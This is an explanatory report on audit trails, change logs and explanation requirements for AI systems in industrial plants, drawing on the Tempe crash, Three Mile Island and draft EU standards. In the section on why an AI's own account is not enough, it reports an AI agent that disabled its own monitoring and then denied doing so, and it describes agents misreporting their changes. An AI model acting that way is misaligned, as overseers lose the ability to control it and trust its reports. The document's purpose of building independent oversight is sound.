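| Explanation as displayed | "Vibration at the drive-end bearing is high" | What did the engineer know when deciding? |
| Full attribution | Vibration 0.55; temperature 0.25 | Did the display leave out something important? |
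| Engineer's action | Opened alarm 09:58; measured 2.4 mm/s by hand 10:20; left pump running | Did anyone respond, and how quickly? |
| Engineer's reason | "Hand reading normal, sensor loose on its mounting" | Did the engineer overrule the alarm or ignore it? |

Timestamps are useful only if the clocks agree. If the alarm server runs two minutes slow, an alarm raised one minute after a pump trips will seem to have come a minute before the trip. The draft logging standard therefore asks developers to explain and justify how accurate their timestamps are.

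The plant needs to record the version of the data-processing program, which is easy to forget. This program turns thousands of raw vibration samples into one figure, 9.6 mm/s, and an update can change that figure, and so the score, while the bearing and the model stay the same. The plant also needs to store the explanation as the engineer saw it. Some versions of SHAP sample the inputs at random, so a recalculated attribution may differ slightly from the original, and a later release of the display may word the explanation differently.

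The record should stay open after the engineer closes the alarm, so that somebody can add the condition of the bearing when a technician next opens the pump. The plant needs that result to check the calibration of the AI's confidence scores.

### Who did what

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners advises plants to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to log the inputs and outputs of both. Suppose a scheduling program reads the pump model's forecast of 40 days and postpones a bearing replacement. If the plant logs only the pump model, an investigator will find a correct record of the forecast and, in another system, a postponement with no apparent reason. For a predictive maintenance system, CISA recommends storing all operating data with timestamps and checking the predictions statistically for unusual values.

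CISA also wants the log to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, when an assistant works through an engineer's account, its actions are logged under the engineer's name. The log might then show that the engineer dismissed an alarm two seconds after it appeared, when the assistant did so while the engineer was away. Similarly, if several AI systems share one account, nobody can tell which of them acted.

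### Replaying a language model

An investigator can check the record by rerunning the pump model. The model's learned parameters do not change in service, so the same readings and versions give the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. If the rerun gives 0.30 instead of the recorded 0.81, part of the record is wrong or missing.

Checking an answer by replaying it doesn't work for most language models, because of the randomness built into them. If a replay has a 99% chance of matching the original at each step, its chance of reproducing a 200-step answer is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

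Turning off the randomness helps but does not guarantee identical text. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with how a busy server divides its work. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change. Suppliers also update models without renaming them, and an assistant that searches work orders will find different ones a month later.

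The plant therefore has to store each answer when the model gives it, along with everything the model received: the question, the supplier's hidden instructions, the documents it retrieved and the results from any other software it called. If the supplier provides the model's thinking text, the plant should keep that too, since Young found in tests that models mentioned the influence of a hint far more often in their thinking text than in their final answers. Replays are still useful for estimating how often the model gives a particular answer. If it identifies the coupling as the cause in 30 of 100 reruns and the bearing in the other 70, an engineer who was told "coupling" received an answer that came up in less than a third of the reruns.

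### Detecting altered records

After an accident, someone may be tempted to change the record, and a hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the input is a single line or a whole book. Changing one digit of the data produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same code.

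1. The system writes the first entry and calculates its code.
2. It copies that code into the second entry, then calculates the code of the second entry as a whole.
3. It continues in the same way, so each code depends on all the entries before it.
4. A checker recalculates the codes from the beginning. If somebody has changed an entry, the codes stop matching from that point on.
5. The plant regularly sends the latest code to an outsider, such as the regulator, who keeps it with the date.

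A simplified example shows the effect, using three percentage scores as the entries. Each code is the remainder when 7 times the previous code, plus the new entry, is divided by 97.

| Entry | Score | Code | Code after somebody changes the first score to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 31 |
| 2 | 12 | 94 | 35 |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 91 |

The last code changes from 19 to 91, although the third score is the same. Step 5 is essential because a forger who controls the whole record can recalculate every later code and leave a chain that looks valid. Comparing the last code with the outsider's copy, 19, exposes the forgery. It also reveals whether somebody has deleted the latest entries, which the chain alone can't show.

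In a press release for its own framework, the VeritasChain Standards Organization proposes combining hash chains, digital signatures and outside copies. A signature shows whose key sealed an entry. The organisation's founder calls the result "mathematical proof", but the proof covers only what happened to an entry after the system wrote it. The chain for pump 417 would preserve the false vibration reading of 9.6 mm/s, just as it would preserve a hand measurement that an engineer invented. It also can't reveal an event that the system never logged.

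An investigator needs evidence from outside the audit trail to check whether an entry was true when it was written. The memory of the hand-held meter might show a measurement at 10:20, and the work order might show that a technician refitted the sensor.

### The logging standard

The draft that defines auditability will become ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging. National standards bodies could vote on it from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that it had just reached the final-draft stage. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), a project entry from the German standards body, refers to a 2026 edition of the international text but lists the German version as a draft.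 A buyer should therefore ask which version a supplier means by "compliant with ISO/IEC 24970".

The 2025 draft describes a log entry as a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and sometimes a severity rating. An entry can be triggered by normal operation, a finding by an automated monitor, or an intervention by a person. The choice of which events to log depends on risk. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what matters until the system is running, so the choice needs to be reviewed during operation.

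The draft standard leaves much of the log's content to the developer. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association VDE, lists error codes, retries, fallbacks and user notifications among the items to log, and notes that the standard sets no fixed format. A supplier could log all of these without storing the explanation that the engineer saw. A plant that wants all the fields in the pump record should write them into the contract.

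CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a European companion draft that relies on ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to help suppliers meet the logging duties in the EU AI Act. It went out for comment in May. It defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning from automatic logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This aim is narrower than EASA's, because a system can work as intended and still cause an accident. The European Commission has not yet recognised a logging standard under the Act. The first standard it recognised covers quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's December bulletin, *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

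### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recorded data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
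|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
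| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds it no longer could, and it began a one-second pause before acting. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. At 0.2 seconds the car began to slow and sounded an alert. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

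Investigators found the fault from the recorded sequence of classifications. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the classification. After each change, the software treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. If the car had recorded only its actions, investigators would have seen a slowdown that started 0.2 seconds before impact, and might have concluded that the sensors detected the woman too late. The radar detected her when the car was roughly 110 metres away, and at 44 mph hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

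The sequence does not show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, which would require an explanation of the individual classifications. A check that the software matched its design would also have missed the discarded positions and the one-second pause, because both were part of Uber's design.

The investigators also needed a record of the operator. A camera inside the car showed that she had been looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. Data from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. Uber could have reviewed recordings of its operators' behaviour but rarely did. In EASA's terms, Uber had the data for the first use, checking that daily operation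 was safe, but the data mainly served the third.

### Records and blame

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. EASA's guidance covers only official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish who was responsible. EASA acknowledges that employers and courts also investigate, and an engineer has no assurance that they will never see the same data.

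Engineers who expect the audit trail to be used to blame them write less in it. "Followed procedure" protects an engineer better than "hand reading normal, but the bearing sounded rough", though the second is far more useful to the plant. Software can make this worse by requiring a typed reason only from engineers who overrule the model, because agreeing then becomes quicker and safer for the engineer. It should ask for a reason whether the engineer agrees or disagrees, with a short list to choose from.

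Managers may also use the record to rank staff by how often they agree with the system. Because most pump alarms are false, an engineer who replaced every flagged bearing without inspecting it would rank above one who judged each alarm correctly. A plant can prevent this by deciding, before the system starts, who may read entries that include names, and by giving everyone else only totals.

### Storage, privacy and supplier access

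Storage needs depend mainly on how much raw data the plant keeps. Suppose the model scores all 1,000 pumps every hour, each record takes 2 kilobytes, and each vibration sensor records 20,000 samples a second at 2 bytes per sample.

| What the plant keeps | Storage per year |
|---|---|
| The records without raw vibration data | 17.5 gigabytes |
| The records and the 10 seconds of vibration behind each score | 3.5 terabytes |
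| All vibration data | 1,260 terabytes |

The middle option lets an analyst repeat the calculation from the raw signal, and costs little more than a disk or two. CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft warns that logging can also slow the AI system down, and it requires developers to specify what happens when the log runs out of memory. A model that only flags pumps can keep running and warn the engineers that it has stopped recording, but a model with the authority to stop pumps should return that authority to them.

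VDE's summary says that a company should keep long term only the logs it needs for legal or regulatory reasons. This rule suits error messages better than pump records, because the plant needs years of outcomes to calibrate its confidence scores. Where harm could be irreversible, CEN-CENELEC's companion draft would require users to keep logs long enough for somebody to identify the harm and trace its cause.

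Records with names, voices or images are personal data. A plant can replace each name with a code and store the list that matches codes to names separately. Deleting a name at someone's request would break a hash chain, so in VeritasChain's framework the system encrypts personal details before it calculates the hash. To delete them, it destroys the encryption key, which makes the details unreadable and keeps the chain valid.

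Suppliers need records of their systems in use to detect drift, but process readings can reveal a plant's output and working patterns. CISA warns that data used for training may remain in the supplier's model, and that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments. It recommends a contract that states where the data will go and whether the supplier may train on it. It also prefers systems in which the plant sends data out, so that the supplier has no standing connection into the control network. Suppliers often need only a summary of the readings.

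If the supplier runs the model on its own servers and holds the only log, the plant has to ask the supplier for evidence about the supplier's own product. The plant should keep a full copy of the log in a format it can read. The contract should also require the supplier to preserve every model version the plant has used, because a log entry that names a version is of little use once nobody can run that version.

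## Change logs

A plant that uses AI has two kinds of change to record in its change log, the part of the audit trail that covers alterations. An AI system may alter the plant or its documents, for example by changing a set point, an alarm limit, control code, a drawing or a maintenance record. People also alter the AI system when they retrain it, change its thresholds, rewrite its prompts (the standing instructions given to a language model) or install a supplier's update.

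Changes made by an AI assistant and changes to its model belong on the same timeline because they can look identical from the control room. If a pump that raised an alarm every day suddenly goes quiet, a technician may have repaired it, the assistant may have raised the alarm limit, or the supplier may have updated the model overnight. Reviewing a new alarm limit takes different knowledge from reviewing a model update. Someone who knows the pump can judge the limit, but judging a retrained model requires test results from many pumps.

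### Management of change

Long before they had AI, process plants used management of change, in which someone reviews and authorises a change before anyone makes it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has required this since 1992 at sites with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. The employer's procedures must cover the technical basis of a change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The rule exempts "replacements in kind", so fitting a new bearing of the same type needs no review, but raising an alarm limit normally does. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework element 12* also covers temporary changes and changes to software and control systems, which would include an update to an AI model.

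*Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), describes two accidents in which staff improvised. In one, in November 1998, a storm cut the power at an oil refinery in Washington State and left a large drum partly filled with hot, tarry oil. The staff had no written procedure for emptying a partly filled drum, and no engineer attended the meeting where they decided what to do. The bottom of the drum felt cool, and sensors on its outside read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (427°C) for a normal full drum. When they opened it, hot vapour poured out and caught fire, killing six people. Only the outer layer had cooled, and a heat calculation would have shown that the rest would take weeks. An AI assistant that relied on the same sensors could easily have recommended opening the drum too. The CSB thinks a team with operating, safety and engineering experience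 would have prevented the accident.

A month earlier, a shift supervisor at a chemical plant in Baltimore left a one-line instruction to clear a blocked reactor with steam. The supervisor meant a short burst, but the night shift applied steam continuously. The steam reacted with the residue, and the reactor exploded and injured four people. A recommendation from an AI assistant can be just as brief, so the plant should reject any that doesn't state both the amount and the duration.

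### Reviewing what an AI system proposes

For AI that only gives advice, CISA suggests putting its recommendations through the plant's existing change process. A proposal to change an alarm limit might go through these steps.

1. The assistant files a request with the present value, the proposed value and the data behind it.
2. An engineer checks the data against a source that the assistant did not use.
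3. People responsible for connected equipment look for side effects. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures*, guidance from the UK safety regulator, warns that these may appear far from the change itself.
4. A person approves, amends or refuses the request. CSB advises matching the approver's seniority to the risk.
5. Somebody makes the change, tests that it did what the request intended, and updates the procedures.

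The main difficulty is the number of change requests. If an assistant files 200 a week and each needs a ten-minute review, the reviewer must spend 33 hours a week on them and will soon start approving requests unread. The plant can limit the number of requests or have the assistant group those that share a cause. It also has to watch for small changes that add up. Nine requests to raise a limit by 0.1 mm/s may each look trivial, but together they raise it by 0.9 mm/s, so the log should show the original design value beside the latest one.

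Some AI systems adjust the plant directly, and nobody can review every adjustment. CISA urges caution with such systems because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. People can instead approve a range, for example by letting the system move a flow set point by up to 5% either way. The log still records every change, and the system needs approval to go further. CISA also suggests using a reading from a different sensor, or a change in the plant's state, as the trigger for a person to step in.

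### A raised alarm limit

Suppose pump 88 moved to heavier duty in October and now vibrates more. An alarm separate from the AI model sounds whenever vibration passes 7.1 mm/s. A maintenance assistant proposes raising that limit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Pump 88, vibration alarm at the drive-end bearing |
| Old value | 7.1 mm/s (also the design value) |
| New value | 8.0 mm/s, until the shutdown on 15 January 2027 |
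| Evidence | 14 alarms since 1 October; hand readings each time between 7.1 and 7.5 mm/s; technician opened the bearing on 9 November and found it sound |
| Reason | The old limit was set for a lighter duty, and constant alarms may hide a real fault |
| Authority | Plant procedure: the assistant may propose alarm limits, and only a reliability engineer may approve them |
| Approver | Reliability engineer, by name, 17 November 2026, 13:50 |
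| Confirmed state | Controller returned 8.0 mm/s at 14:31; a test signal of 8.1 set off the alarm and one of 7.9 did not |
| Way back | Any shift engineer may restore 7.1 mm/s at once, without approval |

The hand readings are the most important evidence. On pump 417, the loose sensor read 9.6 mm/s when the true figure was 2.4. An assistant given only the sensor data and a series of dismissed alarms might have proposed a limit of 10 mm/s. That would have stopped the alarms but left the sensor loose and the alarm useless for detecting a real fault.

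The approver should also consider that the fixed alarm is one of the few checks on pump 88 that do not depend on the AI model, so raising its limit makes the plant rely more on the model. The assistant's stated reason may not be what produced the proposal, but this matters less for a change than for an alarm. The approver is deciding whether the change is sound, and good reasons are enough for that if somebody has checked them.

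Raising an alarm limit is deliberately harder than restoring the old one, because a mistaken increase can hide a failing bearing, while restoring the old limit can at worst bring back some needless alarms.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

The entry for pump 88 records the approved value and, separately, what the controller returned. The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows why a log needs both. On 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened as designed, but it stuck open when it should have closed 13 seconds into the accident.

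The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a control panel light, which operators took to mean that a valve had shut, showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons (120,000 litres) of cooling water, over a third of the system's capacity. The lack of cooling severely damaged the core.

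| | Relief valve | Alarm limit on pump 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Valve closed | 8.0 mm/s |
| Commanded | Power to the valve switched off | 8.0 mm/s sent to the controller |
| Confirmed | Needed evidence from the valve or the pipe below it | 8.0 mm/s read back, and the alarm tested |

The operators did have such evidence. One emergency procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to a hot pipe and discounted the reading. If a plant tolerates a faulty reading, its operators may lose their only way to confirm a change.

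Eight minutes into the accident, an operator found two emergency water valves closed that should have been open. Staff had closed them for a routine test two days before, and investigators could not establish whether someone had forgotten to reopen them or had closed them again by mistake. The delay in emergency water did not significantly affect the outcome, but it distracted the operators. A log entry confirming the valves' positions after the test would have shown which mistake had occurred.

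Reading the alarm limit back is good but incomplete evidence of the change. Some controllers keep a new value only in working memory until somebody saves it, so the old limit may return after a power cut. A second reading after the next restart would catch this.

### Why the AI system's own account is not enough

An AI agent's description of its own changes, however fluent, is an unreliable log because the same system produces both the action and the description, so an error in the action is likely to reappear in the description. If the agent changes pump 98 when it meant to change pump 88, it will probably report that it changed pump 88. The agent can also describe only the commands it sent and the replies it received, like the operators who watched the valve light. If a command had a side effect elsewhere, the agent may never have received any sign of it.

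An agent's account of its own changes can also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a monitoring connection and then told the user it had not (ABC Audio, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Even if an agent makes 1,000 changes a year and describes 990 of them correctly, the ten wrong descriptions will read just like the rest, and an investigator will probably be interested in one of those ten. The agent's account is still worth keeping because no other record contains its stated reason for the change. The old value, the new value and the confirmed state must come from another source, and any mismatch with the account is a reason to look closer.

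### Independent sources of record

| Source | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File comparison | Every line that differs between the approved copy and the present one | The reason, and whether anyone loaded the file into the equipment |
| Controller history | When a set point changed, and under which account | Older events, if the controller overwrites them |
| Stored process readings | Whether the plant behaved differently afterwards | Changes with no effect yet, such as an alarm limit |
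| Inspection on site | The actual position of a valve or condition of a bearing | Anything that happened before or after the visit |

A file comparison takes little effort, and its result is hard to dispute. If the approved request was to change one alarm limit and the comparison shows two changed lines, the extra change is unauthorised, whatever the agent reported. For control code, the engineer should compare the program exported from the controller, because the copy on an office computer may be out of date. The method works less well for drawings, because saving one in a new version of the software can alter thousands of bytes without changing what is drawn. Somebody has to compare the two sheets by eye or with a program designed to compare drawings.

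Maintenance records need a check outside the computer. If an AI assistant closes a work order with "bearing replaced", the stores record should show that a bearing left the shelf.

The comparisons should run on a schedule as well as after each approved change, because an unapproved change comes with no request to trigger them. The agent should have no permission to edit or switch off any of these sources.

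At Three Mile Island, the evidence survived partly by luck. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind events and lost information when it jammed. But the reactor's supplier had installed a separate data recorder for the start-up period and never removed it, and investigators later used the large amount of data it preserved. The nuclear regulator did not require plants to have such a recorder.

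### Manufacturing documents written by AI

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration sent on 2 April, deals with changes to documents. The company, which made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records to comply with FDA rules. The FDA replied that a company may use AI to help create documents but must review them for accuracy and compliance, and that Purolea had broken quality control rules by not doing so.

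Inspectors also found that the company had sold its products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces the intended product. The owner said she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told" her. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

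AI was only one of the company's problems. The inspectors saw insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The company has stopped making drugs. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), the FDA had sent letters about AI before this one, but those concerned whether AI products were themselves medical devices.

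The missing validation shows a limit of reviewing AI-written documents. A reviewer who reads only the text can find a wrong number but is unlikely to notice that the AI left out a whole step. The reviewer needs a list of requirements from another source to check the document against, and the change log should name both the reviewer and the list.

### Why an update can break cases that used to work

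The effects of changing the AI system itself are harder to predict. Threshold changes are the most predictable. If the plant raises the pump model's threshold for flagging a pump for a check from 0.01 to 0.05, only pumps that score between those two figures get a different response. Retraining can change any pump's score, because all the scores depend on the same internal numbers and training does nothing to preserve particular answers that the old model got right. For example, adding data from a new make of pump may change how much weight the model gives to temperature on every other make. Adding a sentence to a language model's prompt can have equally wide effects.

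Suppose the supplier tests an old and a new pump model on the same 1,000 past cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The new model fixes 30 cases and breaks 20, which raises accuracy from 95% to 96%. The supplier can truthfully call this an improvement, but half of the new model's 40 errors are on cases that the old model handled correctly. Engineers who learned from experience to double-check the kinds of cases the old model got wrong have no reason to expect these errors.

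The improvement may also save no money overall. If the 30 fixes are all false alarms, they save 30 manual checks, or €12,000. If one of the 20 broken cases is a failing bearing that the new model misses, it costs €40,000. The new model may not even be more accurate. If the two models were equally accurate overall, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would still occur by chance about one time in five. Anyone can still confirm the 20 failures by rerunning those cases.

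### Retesting and side-by-side running

A plant can guard against bad updates by rerunning a fixed set of past cases after each one. The set should include every failing bearing on record, every incident, and odd cases such as the loose sensor. The supplier should report the overall accuracy and list the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a person should judge each of those cases. The plant might refuse any update that misses a failing bearing the old model caught. It should withhold some of the cases from the supplier, because a model trained on the test cases will pass them without necessarily being any better on others.

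Engineers need to run a language model several times on each test case. If the model gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time, a single run will usually miss the problem, but the chance that 20 runs all succeed is about 12%. After any retraining, the plant also has to recheck the calibration, since a score of 0.81 may now correspond to a different chance of being right.

CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems that may include real hardware, and only then in the working plant. At that last stage, the plant can run both models on the live readings while engineers see only the old model's alarms. With yes/no outputs, the two models in the example disagree on 50 of the 1,000 pumps, so technicians can find out which is better by checking those 50, at a cost of €20,000. These checks won't find the 20 pumps that both models get wrong.

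Side-by-side running gives weak evidence about rare faults, because one round of 1,000 pumps contains only about ten failing bearings. It also can't show how engineers will respond to the new model. If the AI controls equipment, the new version's actions aren't carried out during the test, so nobody sees their consequences.

All of this assumes that the model stays fixed between updates. If it kept learning in service, the plant would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe. Adelard considers that "likely to be infeasible in most cases".

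### Notice to engineers

OSHA requires employers to inform and train the workers whose tasks a change affects before the process restarts. A model update can affect an engineer's work as much as a new valve, even when the screen looks the same. A note like "improved accuracy" doesn't help engineers decide which pumps to check, so a useful notice would include the date, the version, a plain description of the kinds of cases the model now gets wrong ("may miss worn bearings on pumps running at low speed"), and instructions for reporting problems.

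The plant can give notice only if it knows about the update. Its contract should bar the supplier from installing updates without the plant's agreement, and the plant should keep the old version ready to reinstall. CISA also says that suppliers should tell customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even if no update is available yet. It recommends that operators be able to switch AI features off, and that they decide in advance how poor the results must be before the plant goes back to a system without AI.

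### Change plans approved in advance

Full review of every update can be so slow that a plant keeps using a model it knows to be out of date. Since the end of 2022, US law has let makers of medical devices avoid this delay by submitting a predetermined change control plan with their application to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

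A plant could use the same idea for its pump model. The approved plan might allow retraining every three months on new readings from the same sensors, if the new model still catches every failing bearing in the fixed test set and has run beside the old one for a full round. Letting the model stop pumps would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

The plan should also require the plant to compare each update with the version that people originally approved, as well as with the one before it. If each new version may be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the last, four updates could lower accuracy from 95% to 93% in a year without breaking the rule.

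## Whether an explanation should be required

A plant's contract can require much of what its engineers need, including test results, logs and notice of updates. Whether to require explanations is harder to decide, because some regulators and experts would make them compulsory and others doubt that they are worth having. As of December 2026, none of the three main European texts on the subject requires a supplier to explain an output to the engineer who has to act on it. The relevant duties in the EU AI Act have not taken effect, and the aviation and medicines texts are still proposals.

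### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Users must keep the logs for at least six months, but a plant needs years of outcomes to calibrate a confidence score. Article 13 requires suppliers to make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret the outputs and use them properly. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, and overriding or stopping it.

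It is less clear whether these articles require explanations. The instructions for use must cover the system's ability to help explain its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier of the pump model could argue that a calibrated score and a good manual already let an engineer interpret an alarm. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only to the people seriously affected by them, such as rejected job applicants, and it excludes critical infrastructure.

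The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed the high-risk duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products such as lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The new dates are fixed, so companies should not expect another extension if the standards are late again.

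A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A water company that installs a pump model in November 2027 may therefore never benefit from these duties. Suppliers will have an incentive to argue that retraining is not a significant design change, although it can alter every pump's score.

### Aviation

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires lawmakers to take them into account when they write aviation rules. EASA responded in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It is meant to start with the parts of aviation that the Act names and cover the others later.

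*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would carry this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. When EASA listed its recent work for Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026, it included the first proposal and the new draft of its guidance but no second proposal. EASA told the same authorities that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context", so an applicant would have to argue how much explanation is enough for each system.

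### The draft annex for medicines

Medicine makers in Europe must follow a code called good manufacturing practice (GMP). Annex 22 would be its first part devoted to AI. Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) invited comments from 7 July to 7 October 2025.

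Of the three texts, PIC/S's *Annex 22* is the most specific about explanation. It covers "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. During testing, the system should record which inputs contributed to each classification, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps where they apply, and somebody should review those inputs before approving the results. The system should also log a confidence score for each test output. If the score is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model return "undecided".

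These explanations go to the people who approve the model. The draft does not require the system to show one to the operator who later acts on an output. Reviewing explanations before approval works well for catching some faults. Somebody reviewing attributions for hundreds of test pumps would repeatedly see the logger type at the top, while an engineer with a single alarm might not find it suspicious. But that review would not help an engineer whose vibration sensor works loose after testing.

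For critical uses, the draft allows only models that don't change during use and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes language models and other generative AI. It also requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most companies have never measured the error rate of the people who do the job now.

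The text is still changing. EMA (2026) reported in February that it had received about 1,300 comments and expected to publish a final version by the end of the year. Industry associations wanted permission to use language models in critical work under strong safeguards, and EMA held a two-day workshop on that possibility at the end of June. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include how far guardrails (automatic limits on what a model may do) can catch fabricated data, and who steps in when the guardrails fail.

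The inspectors' work plan, summarised in GMP Publishing's *EMA*, sets a target date of the fourth quarter of 2026 for Annex 22. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. By 12 November, PIC/S had announced the adoption of several other documents that autumn, but not Annex 22. A manufacturer planning for 2027 should treat the ban on generative AI as the published position, but one that may be relaxed.

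### The argument for a requirement

The case for making explanations compulsory in operations has four premises.

1. The engineer answers for the decision.
2. To answer for it, the engineer must be able to judge the output.
3. Judging the output requires the reasons for it.
4. Current methods supply those reasons.

If all four premises are true, a supplier who provides no explanation leaves engineers responsible for something they cannot judge, and a regulator has good reason to forbid that.

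### Who answers for the decision

European air law makes the pilot-in-command responsible for the operation of the aircraft, whether or not that pilot is at the controls. Drapeau similarly argues that a person and a model can share the work on medicines, but only the person can sign. The FDA took the same position in its letter to Purolea, the drug maker that had used AI to write its procedures.

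But people who answer for a decision can also be blamed for somebody else's design. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, although investigators had found faults in Uber's software. Requiring explanations could make this worse, because a supplier could argue after an accident that the engineer had seen the reasons and accepted them. A rule that requires explanations should therefore state that providing one does not shift responsibility from the supplier to the user.

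The premise also becomes less plausible as the system gains authority. It fits a model that only flags pumps, but at EASA's highest AI levels there may be no engineer present to take responsibility. EASA advises authorities to ask applicants who is responsible in that case, and whether people could realistically perform their assigned role when something goes wrong.

### Judging the output or its source

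An engineer who cannot tell true alarms from false ones can only accept all of them or none. Replacing every flagged bearing in a round would waste about €198,000 on healthy pumps, and the engineer's signature on each work order would add nothing.

Still, people responsibly act on outputs that they can't judge one by one. A technician who reads 2.4 mm/s from a hand-held meter doesn't know how its circuits produced the figure, but relies on the meter's calibration certificate and years of experience with that type of meter. An engineer could rely in the same way on a model with a good enough record. A record in which only 16% of alarms were real is not good enough, but a calibrated score of 0.95 might be, at the plant where somebody checked the calibration.

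The medicines draft treats the two kinds of assurance as partly interchangeable. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it has to describe that person's responsibility, monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task, and keep records. For critical work, the person may have to review every output.

The exchange is fair only if the reviewers can find errors. Drapeau suggests testing whether they can spot particular failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A pass would count only for the system, version and task tested, so reviewers would have to requalify after an important update. Such testing is demanding, but it gives much better evidence of a reviewer's ability to find errors than a certificate in "AI awareness" does.

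### Whether judging needs reasons

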